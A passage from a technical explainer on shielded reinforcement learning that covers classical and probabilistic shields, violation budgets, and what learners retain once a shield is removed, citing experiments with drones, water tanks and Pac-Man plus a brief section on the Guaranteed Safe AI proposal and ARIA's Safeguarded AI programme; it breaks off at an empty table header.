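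Convergence means only that the learner finds the best policy the shield permits. If the heater used the least energy when the level was between 95 and 99 litres, the shield's limits of 97 and 93 litres would prevent the learner from keeping the level there.

In the tank experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues ran two standard model-free algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, with and without a shield. All the versions reached an optimal policy, so the learners didn't need a shield to converge, but the shielded ones took significantly less time. The safety proof also applies to the *Seaquest* learner, although the convergence argument doesn't, because deep neural networks generally come with no guarantee of convergence even without a shield.

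### Is a shielded system still model-free?

A system with a shield isn't model-free as a whole. Könighofer and colleagues describe shielded reinforcement learning as a combination of model-based methods and deep reinforcement learning, and Heck and colleagues call shielding a model-based technique. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this need is unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state, because without such a model there is no way to know which actions are permitted.

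The label "model-free" describes only the learner in a shielded system. Unlike a model-based agent, the learner still can't compare the outcomes of different actions in advance. The shield gives it a list of permitted actions or a replacement action, but no prediction of the next state. In the tank example, the learner can't use the shield to find out how high the water will be in three seconds.

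The distinction is less clear for some post-shields. In one version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner receives a penalty for an action that the shield blocked. If the learner submits a ranking of three actions and the shield rejects them all, the learner can update four scores after a single step, one for each rejected action and one for the action that the shield executed. The three penalties come from the shield's world model, not from events in the environment. Training on predicted outcomes is normally a feature of model-based agents. The learner still has no model of its own, but its scores now contain information from the shield's model.

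Penalizing the learner for unsafe choices doesn't move the guarantee from the shield to the learner. A penalty lowers an action's score, but later rewards or forgetting can raise it again. A designer could also give the learner information from the model as an input, but nothing would force the learner to act on it. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training, even when the learner has been penalized for unsafe choices, because the final policy may still contain them.

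### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same division of labour for much more capable AI systems. Their "guaranteed safe AI" combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which gives a proof or a probability bound that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system was produced or whether anyone can interpret it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, concedes that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. It may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a monitor can switch to a cautious backup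 when observations contradict it. This is the same idea as a faithful abstraction, and it is most convincing where engineers understand the system well. The reply does not cover chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research in favour of extending its verification tools because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, as he explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged a timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" to be less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more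 resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

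## What does the learner learn behind a shield, and can the shield be removed?

A shield keeps even a random policy safe, so its guarantee doesn't require the learner to learn anything about danger. The learner may still pick up safe habits over thousands of flights behind the shield. An engineer might want to remove the shield eventually, for example because it is overly cautious, and could do so if those habits were reliable. What the learner learns depends partly on how the training software scores choices the shield overrules.

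### Crediting a corrected action

Suppose the drone is in the cell next to the building, where west is the only safe move. The learner chooses north, a post-shield changes the move to west, and the drone receives a reward of −1 for the time spent. The learner uses this reward to update its score for west. Whether and how it should update the score for north is less clear, because the drone never flew north.

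Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two answers. The software can punish the proposed action, say with a reward of −10. The score for north then falls below the score for west, and the learner tends to stop proposing north without ever having crashed. Alternatively, the software can give north the reward of the executed action. Choosing north now has exactly the same effect as choosing west, so the two scores converge to the same value:

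Q(s, north) = Q(s, west) = −1 + γV(s′),

where s′ is the cell to the west and V(s′) is the best score available there. The learner has no reason to prefer west, and an optimal policy may go on choosing north forever.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. If the learner has received west's rewards for choosing north, the shield is still needed because a drone that chooses north without it hits the building on one flight in ten. Punishment makes this choice less likely, but the learner is punished only for actions it has tried, in states it has visited. A neural network may still give an unsafe action the highest score in a state it has rarely encountered.

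The learner can learn even less behind a pre-shield. North is not on the list of allowed actions, so a learner with a table never chooses it or updates its score. If the table starts with zeros and the allowed moves end up with negative scores because they take time, north still has a score of 0 at the end of training. If the shield were then removed, the learner would choose north immediately, because 0 is the highest score in the row.

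Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield executed, because a post-shield can otherwise disrupt the association between actions and rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for the critic, the part of many algorithms that estimates the scores. This keeps the scores accurate, since the drone did fly west. However, if the learner updates only the executed action, it gets no signal that north was a mistake.

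### A comparison of the options

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) tested these options on two standard control problems, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor in position despite disturbances. They used five common model-free algorithms, counting the discrete and continuous versions of one algorithm separately, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

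They also compared three ways of enforcing safety, all using the same set of safe states. Masking is another name for pre-shielding. Replacement and projection are both forms of post-shielding. In replacement, the shield substitutes another safe action, here picked at random. In projection, it substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. For example, if the learner proposes too much thrust, projection applies the largest safe thrust.

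All three methods prevented every violation, while the unshielded learners still committed some after their rewards had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average and relied on the shield significantly less than the other two. Projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions may remain at the next step, and small numerical errors can leave the projection without a solution. Masking is easy to implement when there are only a few discrete actions, but the version for continuous actions gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

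Penalizing the proposed action led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection, and the reward exceeded the average of the unshielded learners. Updating the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that it hurt with replacement because the learner's own policy may hardly ever choose the replacement action. The harm was most visible in an on-policy algorithm, a type designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using a penalty where possible, and updating the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from actions chosen by another policy.

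The intervention rate roughly measures how much the learner has learned from the shield. By this measure, penalties teach it some of the shield's information about danger. But even a rate of zero would apply only to the situations that came up during training. The two tasks are also small, and Krasowski and colleagues caution that a constant penalty could fail elsewhere if the learner finds a way to exploit it.

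### Why shields often speed up learning

Alshiekh and colleagues found earlier that penalties can also hinder learning. In their grid worlds, a robot with a table of scores had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the smaller grid, it was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and on the larger one it had to avoid an opponent circling the centre. The shielded robots tended to learn faster, and only the unshielded ones received negative rewards. On the larger grid, however, only the shielded robot that proposed three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path. The shielded robots that received penalties or proposed only one action settled on a worse path.

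On the smaller grid, an unshielded robot that received a large penalty for unsafe actions did not reach the maximum reward, but a shielded robot with penalties and three ranked actions did. In the car experiment, where the learner was a neural network, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, even though it received no penalty for corrected actions. In the water tank experiment, the learners also reached an optimal policy sooner with a shield.

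Könighofer and colleagues later demonstrated the effect in their simulation with two drones. The learner's drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building or the other drone, which the pre-shield's model treats as an opponent trying to cause a collision. The learner receives a reward for reaching the target and penalties for collisions and for each step. In results averaged over five training runs, the shielded learner converged much faster than the unshielded one and never collided. The unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

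According to Könighofer and colleagues, avoiding the second drone is the hard part of the task, and the shield handles it. The shielded learner therefore has less reason to learn how to avoid that drone. It earns about the same reward as the unshielded learner, but it may not have learned evasion, which the unshielded learner had to learn. Pranger and Könighofer likewise write that a worst-case shield lets the agent focus on its task instead of discovering how to avoid an adversary by trial and error.

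A shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise. For example, a drone that has never been blown into a wall has less experience of what the wind can do. A post-shield may also hinder exploration by replacing many choices with the same action, though picking a replacement similar to the learner's choice reduces this problem. If the shield is very cautious, the best behaviour it permits may be poor. In the simulation with wind, the shield that allowed no risk led to a lower final reward than the shields that allowed some.

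In the long run, a shield need not reduce the learner's performance any more than safety itself requires. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) considers a safety filter that works like a post-shield. It presents a proof that a policy trained without regard to this filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. This extends the case for separating safety from performance, but the proof does not show how quickly the policy reaches that level. The result also applies to the policy and the filter together, so it gives no reason to expect the policy to be safe without the filter.

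### The same model as information and as a barrier

If the shield's model contains what the learner needs to know, one could give the learner that information instead of blocking its actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested this in environments where the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, a drone in fog might be in any of several cells.

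The information came from a state estimator, which keeps a set B of all the states the agent may currently be in. When the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce the observation z}.

This update needs only a partial model, which specifies the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The shield uses the same sets and allows an action only if every set that could result is still in the winning region. Carr and colleagues tested the learner with and without the shield, and in each case with and without the estimator's set as an extra input.

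Carr and colleagues used six small grid worlds. In one, a rover has to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy, but receives only noisy readings of its position and battery. In another, the agent moves through a maze of traps that it can detect only when it is already in one. The other tasks are collecting rocks that may be dangerous, avoiding patrolling robots, escaping a faster robot, and catching a robot before it leaves. Their appendix lists 270 states for the rover's world, 331 for the one with the rocks and 4,232 for the escape from the faster robot, all tiny by the standards of model checking. Each shield took at most a few minutes to compute. The main learner was REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and it trained for 5,000 episodes. They report that the main observations generally also held for the four other deep learning algorithms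 they tried.

Only the shielded learners never violated the specification. The estimator alone did not make exploration safe, because it tracks where the agent may be now, not what its next action may cause. Carr and colleagues use the example of switching on a light, which is normally useful but dangerous if there is a gas leak. The estimator helps the learner distinguish a room that may contain gas from one that doesn't, but the learner still has to find out what switching on the light does when there is gas.

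Both aids improved learning, but the shield helped more than the estimator. In the maze, an agent that moved at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore received the reward for reaching the exit much more often, which matters when there are few other rewards to learn from. The estimator still helped the shielded learner, which needed roughly 2,000 episodes to make sense of its observations in the maze without it.

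The shield made little difference when the agent had to escape the faster robot. An agent moving at random reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield rarely restricted the agent's choices there, and many of the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway. Much of the difficulty of these tasks also comes from partial observability. When Carr and colleagues made the full state visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the optimal policy in all six worlds, even without a shield.

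### Switching the shield off

Carr and colleagues also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the shield was active with probability p, which they lowered from 1 to 0. While p was high, the shield still blocked most unsafe actions, but the learner could occasionally take one and receive the negative reward.

| Shield during training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
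|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

The numbers are averages over the six worlds. The paper labels them violations per episode, but an agent can commit at most one violation per episode, so they are presumably totals. If so, the learner without a shield violated the specification in 63% of its 5,000 training episodes. The learner that lost its shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes can't have committed any violations before then, so its 1,867 violations occurred in 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes. It had learned to make some good decisions while shielded, but it still relied heavily on the shield.

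Phasing the shield out worked much better. Part of the improvement during learning came from the shield being on some of the time. The difference after learning, 5 violations instead of 502, is harder to explain unless the learner had picked up much of what the shield had been doing. It learned partly by committing violations, as unshielded learners do, but needed far fewer of them. Learning this way may be acceptable in a simulator, or where a violation is only inconvenient. Carr and colleagues suggest removing shields when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not safety-critical.

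The paper's table does not support the abstract's claim that the agents "remain safe" once the shield is off. By the paper's own account, phasing out the shield cannot prevent violations completely.

### Learners that depend on their shield

More recent work has found much stronger dependence on the shield. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies that are meant to work without a safety filter, partly by teaching them to imitate the filtered controller. In a simulation with three agents and four obstacles, a learner using the algorithm SAC without this imitation training collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. A learner using IQL, which stays closer to the actions in its training data, collided in 8.0% under the same conditions.

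The paper attributes SAC's failure to action aliasing, in which several proposed actions lead to the same executed action, so the learner cannot tell them apart by their results. The drone's learner has the same problem when north and west earn the same score. With the imitation part restored, none of the policies collided in the training setting, but in a crowd of 16 agents, without further training, they collided in 2% to 13% of episodes. Without imitation, SAC and IQL collided in every episode in the crowd, because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions.

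*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), by contrast, makes dependence on the filter part of the design. The robots use the same filter in training and in deployment, which the paper calls critical to the method. Each policy experiences the effects of the filter's corrections and learns to avoid unnecessary ones. Removing the filter would put the policy in an environment it has never trained in.

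### Why good behaviour without a shield is not a guarantee

Suppose an engineer removes the shield and the drone completes 300 test flights without a crash. A policy that crashes on 1% of flights would pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. More flights would give a tighter estimate, but only for the same policy under the same conditions. The crowd of 16 agents shows how misleading a perfect record can be when conditions change. The policy may change too. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* points out that agents that keep exploring after learning may still violate safety.

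The classical shield's theorem doesn't cover runs without the shield, so the engineer would have to prove that the final policy is safe on its own. Carr and colleagues note that this analysis may be simpler than one that has to include the shield. But the engineer would still need a world model to establish what happens when the drone flies north next to a building.

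## What is guaranteed when harm can only be made unlikely?

A classical shield exists only if the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. Many systems do not meet this condition. For example, a drone's motor can fail on any flight, whichever route it takes. The engineer then has to accept some probability of harm and set a limit on it, which a probabilistic shield is supposed to enforce. To see what such a shield can guarantee, we will assume for now that its model is correct, including every probability.

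### Why zero risk is often out of reach

Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, the parts that carry out an agent's commands, which rarely fail but can fail catastrophically. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic. A safety game that includes them lets the environment break the sensor at every step, so the agent may have no way to win. Similarly, a drone cannot rule out a collision with an aircraft whose pilot flies erratically. An MDP can instead assign a probability to each failure, such as one in ten thousand sensor readings.

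A limit on the probability of harm usually needs a time span. If a drone crashes with probability 0.001 in each hour of flight, it has a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 hours, and that chance approaches 100% as flight time increases. A limit that covered all future time would again allow the drone only to stay on the ground. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often count only violations within a finite horizon of h steps. The horizon can be the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure.

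### Computing the smallest possible risk

A probabilistic shield starts from the smallest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve. Let xₕ(s) be this minimum for state s over the next h steps. Then

xₕ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe,

x₀(s) = 0 if s is safe, and otherwise

xₕ(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′).

The last line averages the risk over the possible next states for each action and picks the action with the lowest average. This replaces the safety game's backward computation, which assumed the worst next state. The new computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

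Take the part of the drone's grid where it can only fly north or east. Each move has a 0.1 chance of ending up northeast of where it started, and a building runs along the eastern edge for several rows. The smallest possible risks are:

| Drone's position | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Next to the building | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 |
| One cell further west | 0 | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| Two cells further west | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

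In the safety game, all three positions count as dangerous because the wind could blow the drone east every time. Once probabilities are included, the westernmost position is almost harmless, because harm would take three gusts in a row.

The shield then compares the risk of each action with a threshold ε. It allows action a in state s if

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′) ≤ ε.

With a horizon of three steps and ε = 0.05, the drone may fly north from the next cell to the west, at a risk of 0.028. It may not fly east from there, because the risk would be 0.19 even if it then flew as safely as possible. If a gust carries the drone to a cell where every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing or allowing only the safest action.

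Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold in their earlier probabilistic shields, which they call δ-shields. A δ-shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. They chose a relative threshold because there are states in which every action is risky, for example when ghosts have almost surrounded Pac-Man. A fixed threshold could block every action there, while a δ-shield always leaves the safest one.

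The relative threshold has a drawback when the safest action carries no risk. Any positive risk exceeds every multiple of zero, so for any δ above zero the δ-shield blocks every risky action, however small the risk, just as a classical shield would.

In *Pac-Man*, shields of this kind helped a great deal but did not make the player safe. Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, which had one ghost, a shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. A ghost still caught the player in the other 16%, since a game ends only when he has collected all the dots or been caught. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the share of games won rose from 4% to 40%.

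### Taking the same risk four times

The threshold limits the probability of harm only for one decision at a time. Könighofer and colleagues use a four-step example to show how this differs from a limit over all the steps. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes harm with probability 0.1. Suppose B is a short cut through a narrow gap between buildings and A is the way round. If the specification limits the probability of harm over all four steps to 0.1, the agent can take the short cut once, but taking it twice would exceed the limit.

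The shield computes the risk of B at the first gap as 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The 0 is there because the agent could choose A at every later gap. The risk equals the threshold, so the shield allows B. If the drone gets through, the shield repeats the calculation at the second gap with the same result, and again at the third and fourth. A learner that always takes the short cut comes to harm with probability

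1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344.

| Short cuts the learner takes | Probability of harm |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.344 |

Every row has the same shield and the same correct model, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the learner. A learner that tosses a coin at each gap has a risk of about 0.185, which is also over the limit. To promise a risk of at most 0.1, engineers need to know that the learner will not take the short cut too often, and they have no such assurance for a model-free learner in the middle of training. They can still promise at most 0.344 for any learner, because no policy can do worse in this environment, but with 20 gaps instead of four that bound would rise to 0.88.

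A classical shield allows zero risk at each step, so the total risk stays zero over any number of steps. But if each step may carry a small risk, a rule based only on the current step cannot keep the total down.

Könighofer and colleagues know this and describe two alternatives. The shield could block B everywhere, which works in the example but in general can leave the agent with no allowed action even though safe policies exist. Or it could allow B only if the agent has not already taken it. They consider the second option conservative and hard to compute, because it restricts the agent for risks it has already survived. They prefer to judge each step afresh, consistent with the idea that a shield should allow any action after which the agent can still satisfy the specification.

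This view has some merit, because a drone that has passed three gaps has not crashed, and its risk at the fourth is 0.1 whatever it did before. But someone who sends out 1,000 drones under a limit of 0.1 expects to lose at most about 100, and about 344 would crash if the learners were reckless.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a sequence of bad choices could violate the specification with high probability. They mentioned a stricter rule, which rates each action by assuming the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. This would give a real guarantee, but it could leave some states without any permitted action. They also relaxed their shield whenever the learner stopped making progress, so the learner's performance also affects how much risk the system takes.

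The δ-shield blocks B in the four-gap example because A carries no risk, but it fails to keep risk within the limit in a similar example by Heck and colleagues. The agent passes two gaps and then a final stretch with an unavoidable risk of 0.1, and the limit on total risk is 0.2. At each gap, the lowest achievable risk over the rest of the route is 0.19 with the short cut and 0.1 without it. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both short cuts, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 0.271, which exceeds the limit.

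### The drone in the wind

How much this gap in the guarantee matters in practice depends on the learner and the environment. Könighofer and colleagues used their simulation of a drone delivery in the wind to test shields that evaluate each step separately. The wind blows in a particular direction in each cell and has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. They computed pre-shields with a 20-step horizon and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, then trained one learner with each shield and one without a shield.

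The lower the threshold, the fewer crashes occurred during training. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them than the unshielded drone did. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly round a building. The drone learned faster and earned a higher reward with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with a threshold of 0 or no shield. Könighofer and colleagues attribute this to a smaller search space, since these two shields rule out the most dangerous routes but leave most of the useful ones.

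The result supports allowing a little risk, but it does not establish that the drone's crash probability stayed below 3% or 5% per flight. Suppose the drone flies past ten cells where the wind has a 5% chance of blowing it into a wall, and it could safely move away from the wall at any point. A threshold of 0.05 allows each of these moves, although together they carry a crash risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The learner in the simulation had a reason to avoid such a route because its reward function penalised crashes. The low number of crashes was therefore due to both the shield and the learner, and a learner with a different reward might have taken more of the risks the shield allowed.

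### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The classical shield makes every policy safe and never changes one that is already safe. Heck and colleagues call these two properties strong safety and strong permissiveness. When some risk is acceptable, a policy is safe if its probability of harm stays within a set limit. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state environment in which no shield has both properties.

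Their main example uses a limit of 0.5 and actions that lead to certain harm, but the argument is the same with milder numbers. Suppose the wind carries a drone into the left street or the right street, each with probability 0.5. Each street has a safe way through and a short cut that ends in a crash with probability 0.2. The limit is 0.1. Consider three policies:

- "Left only" takes the short cut in the left street and the safe way in the right one. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it respects the limit.
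- "Right only" does the reverse and also has a risk of 0.1.
- "Both" takes the short cut in whichever street the drone reaches. Its risk is 0.2, so it breaks the limit.

The wind has now carried the drone into the left street, and the learner chooses the short cut. The policy could be "left only" or "both", and the shield cannot distinguish them because they differ only in what the drone would have done in the right street. If the shield blocks the short cut, it interferes with "left only", which is safe. If it allows the short cut, it has to block the one in the right street, because otherwise "both" would break the limit. That interferes with "right only", which is also safe.

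It is difficult for a shield to keep the probability of harm within a limit, because that probability depends on everything that might have happened and the shield observes only what did happen. The classical shield avoids this difficulty because its limit is zero, so it forbids any action that can lead to harm, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere.

The theorem concerns shields that receive the history and the learner's current choice. A program with access to the learner's entire policy could distinguish "left only" from "both", but its answer would be valid only until the learner's next update.

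### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues develop shields that keep one and weaken the other. These shields differ in their assumptions about the paths the drone did not follow.

An optimistic shield takes it that the agent would have been as careful as possible on every other path. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the path the agent actually took:

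incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)].

Here V(sₖ) is the smallest possible risk in the state at step k, Q(sₖ, dₖ) is the smallest possible risk after the agent's choice dₖ, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability that the run would reach this point. The shield allows a choice as long as the total does not exceed the limit minus the smallest possible risk at the start.

At the four gaps, this works well for a learner that makes definite choices. The first short cut adds 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. But in the two streets, either short cut adds only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the shield allows both, and the total risk is 0.2. The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness but not strong safety.

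A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as reckless as possible on every other path and will be from now on. Each careful choice lowers this worst-case risk, and the shield allows a risky choice only if the worst case stays within the limit. At the four gaps, the agent must fly the long way round the first three buildings before it may take the short cut at the last gap. In the two streets, the shield blocks both short cuts. It has strong safety, but it blocks many safe policies.

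A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the two streets, one saturated shield allows the short cut on the left and blocks the one on the right, and another does the opposite. A third allows each short cut with a probability of up to one half. All three reach the limit of 0.1, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over another. Which safe policies the shield blocks must therefore depend on the designer's choice or on the order in which the shield encounters the policies.

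Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of situations and choices from the agent's past runs. They add each choice to the allowed list if even the worst policy that the longer list permits would respect the limit. The offline version uses an existing log. The online version updates the shield after each episode, so it blocks a new choice the first time but may allow it in the next episode.

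Updating the shield immediately would break the guarantee, although it would spare the agent that first refusal. Suppose every run starts with the cautious shield. If the wind carries the drone to the left, the shield checks the left short cut, finds its risk acceptable and allows it. It does the same for the right short cut if the wind carries the drone to the right. Each of the two resulting shields is safe, but a learner that always takes the short cut is allowed to do so in both streets and has a risk of 0.2.

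### How these shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and the power management of a battery-driven device. In each, they tried three agents (one that ignored safety, one trained to be timid and one that acted at random) with three limits, making 36 combinations. They also tested an additive δ-shield, which compares its threshold with the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

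The results for the agent that ignored safety in the smaller drone delivery task are typical of the trade-off. Without a shield, this agent came to harm with probability 0.24.

| Shield | Harm, limit 0.05 | Actions allowed | Harm, limit 0.2 | Actions allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classical | 0 | 21% | 0 | 21% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 21% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.001 | 21% | 0.240 | about 100% |
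| Optimistic | 0.234 | 81% | 0.242 | about 100% |
| Online | 0.049 | 25% | 0.160 | 54% |
| Offline | 0.050 | 26% | 0.200 | 66% |

The additive δ-shield behaved almost like a classical shield at one setting and like no shield at the other. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. Where it stayed within the limit, it sometimes allowed more than the safe shields did. The optimistic shield often had little effect. In the corridor, the random agent came to harm with a probability of about 0.73 both with and without it, even when the limit was 0.05. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one everywhere, so its more elaborate bookkeeping had almost no benefit.

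The offline and online shields were in most cases the most permissive of those that kept to the limit. The offline shield used a million steps of the agent's own behaviour, although in most cases it came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000. Storing the allowed choices took up to about 430 megabytes, compared with a few megabytes for the simpler shields. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 queries a second, enough for many robots. To make good use of a limited risk allowance, a shield generally has to track how much of it the agent has already used. A version that ignored the history and looked only at the current state needed less memory but was often considerably more restrictive.

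### Carrying a violation budget

A single number can serve as that memory. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add to each state a violation budget q, which is the probability of a violation that the shield still allows for the rest of the run. The budget at the start equals the overall limit. When the agent chooses an action a, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to each state s′ that the action might lead to. The shield accepts this only if

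Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ q and v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

β(s′) is the smallest possible risk in state s′, or a slight overestimate of it. The left-hand condition prevents the agent from handing out more risk than it has. The right-hand one prevents it from entering a state with a budget that no policy could keep to. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the agent has to set aside a budget of 1 for it.

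At the first of the four gaps, the budget is 0.1. If the agent wants to take the short cut, it has to satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1.

The only solution is v = 0. If the drone gets through the first short cut, it has no budget left at the second gap, where another short cut would require 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0, which is impossible. If it takes the long way round at the first gap, it keeps the full 0.1 for later. With an overall limit of 0.19, the drone would have 0.1 left after the first short cut, just enough for another one.

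The budget need not cover a whole number of short cuts. With a limit of 0.15, the agent has about 0.056 left after the first short cut. That is too little for a second, but the agent may take one with a probability of 0.56, because the method allows random choices between actions as long as they stay within the budget on average.

The proof that the limit holds is by induction on n. The claim is that in every state with budget v, the probability of a violation within the next n steps is at most v. For n = 0 this is true, because only an unsafe state counts as a violation at that point, and its budget is 1. If the claim is true for n steps, then in a state with budget q, the probability of a violation within n + 1 steps is at most Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), which the shield keeps at or below q. The claim is therefore true for every number of steps, and so for the whole run, however long it lasts.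 Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state their theorem for policies that depend only on the current state and budget, but the induction doesn't use this restriction, so it also works for a learner that changes its policy during training.

The limit holds however cautious the learner is. A reckless learner uses up its budget at the first gap and has to fly the long way round from then on, while a cautious one may never use it. Both stay within 0.1. With the budget, the guarantee therefore depends once more on the shield and its model, not on the learner. But the budget counts past risks against the agent even if nothing went wrong, which Könighofer and colleagues wanted to avoid. A limit on the whole run requires this, because it covers every drone that took a risk, including those that did not survive.

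The budget also shows what it takes to get round the impossibility theorem. In the two streets, the agent has to divide its budget before the wind decides where it goes, so that

0.5 × v(left) + 0.5 × v(right) ≤ 0.1.

"Left only" is possible with budgets of 0.2 and 0, and "right only" with 0 and 0.2. "Both" would need 0.2 in each street, which the shield rejects. The learner can therefore use every safe policy and no unsafe one. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues, because their shields must allow or block a choice without information about the agent's plans for the other street, whereas here the agent has committed itself in advance.

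The commitment does not require the learner to have a world model. The learner does not have to predict anything correctly, even though Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call the assigned budgets "predictions". It can learn by trial and error which divisions of the budget lead to more reward, as it does with actions. The shield does the arithmetic with its own transition probabilities, and the software converts whatever the neural network produces into a choice that satisfies both conditions. A poor division reduces the learner's reward but cannot raise the risk above the limit.

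The usual way to compute the smallest possible risk is to repeat the recursion from zero until the numbers hardly change. The results approach the true values from below, so stopping early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a method that also yields an upper bound. The limit still holds when the shield overestimates the risk, though the best policy behind the shield may then earn slightly less reward than the best of all policies that respect the limit, whereas with exact values it earns as much.

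They tested the method on grid worlds, a video-streaming buffer and a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost, whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. They compared it with the same algorithm without a shield and with two methods of constrained training. The shielded learner kept to the limit throughout training and afterwards. The two constrained methods also seemed to learn the limit, but neither found a good policy in every environment.

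The budget slowed learning somewhat in most environments, since the learner has to handle more states and more choices. The delay was greatest in a grid world where a bridge crosses a field of lava. Each move had a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction, and the agent had to stay out of the lava with at least 99% probability. The unshielded learner immediately found the direct route, which was too risky. The shielded learner took much longer to find the way across the bridge, though none of the tasks required more than 100,000 steps.

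Unlike a classical shield, a budget depends on the exact probabilities in the model, such as whether a gust blows the drone into a building on 10% or 12% of flights. Engineers need to adjust it when they know those probabilities only approximately. *ProSh* (2025) takes its risk values from a learned critic instead of a given model, so its guarantee holds only up to the critic's error.

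## What happens when the shield's model is wrong?

A classical shield doesn't use probabilities, so errors in them don't affect it. But it can fail to prevent an accident if something happens that its model rules out, or if its estimate of the current state is wrong.

### Four kinds of error

The hot-water tank can illustrate all four. It holds 100 litres, and its shield assumes that at most 2 litres a second flow in. The shield lets the learner open the valve at any level up to 93 litres, after which the valve must stay open for three seconds.

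| Error | Example | Effect | Visible in the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
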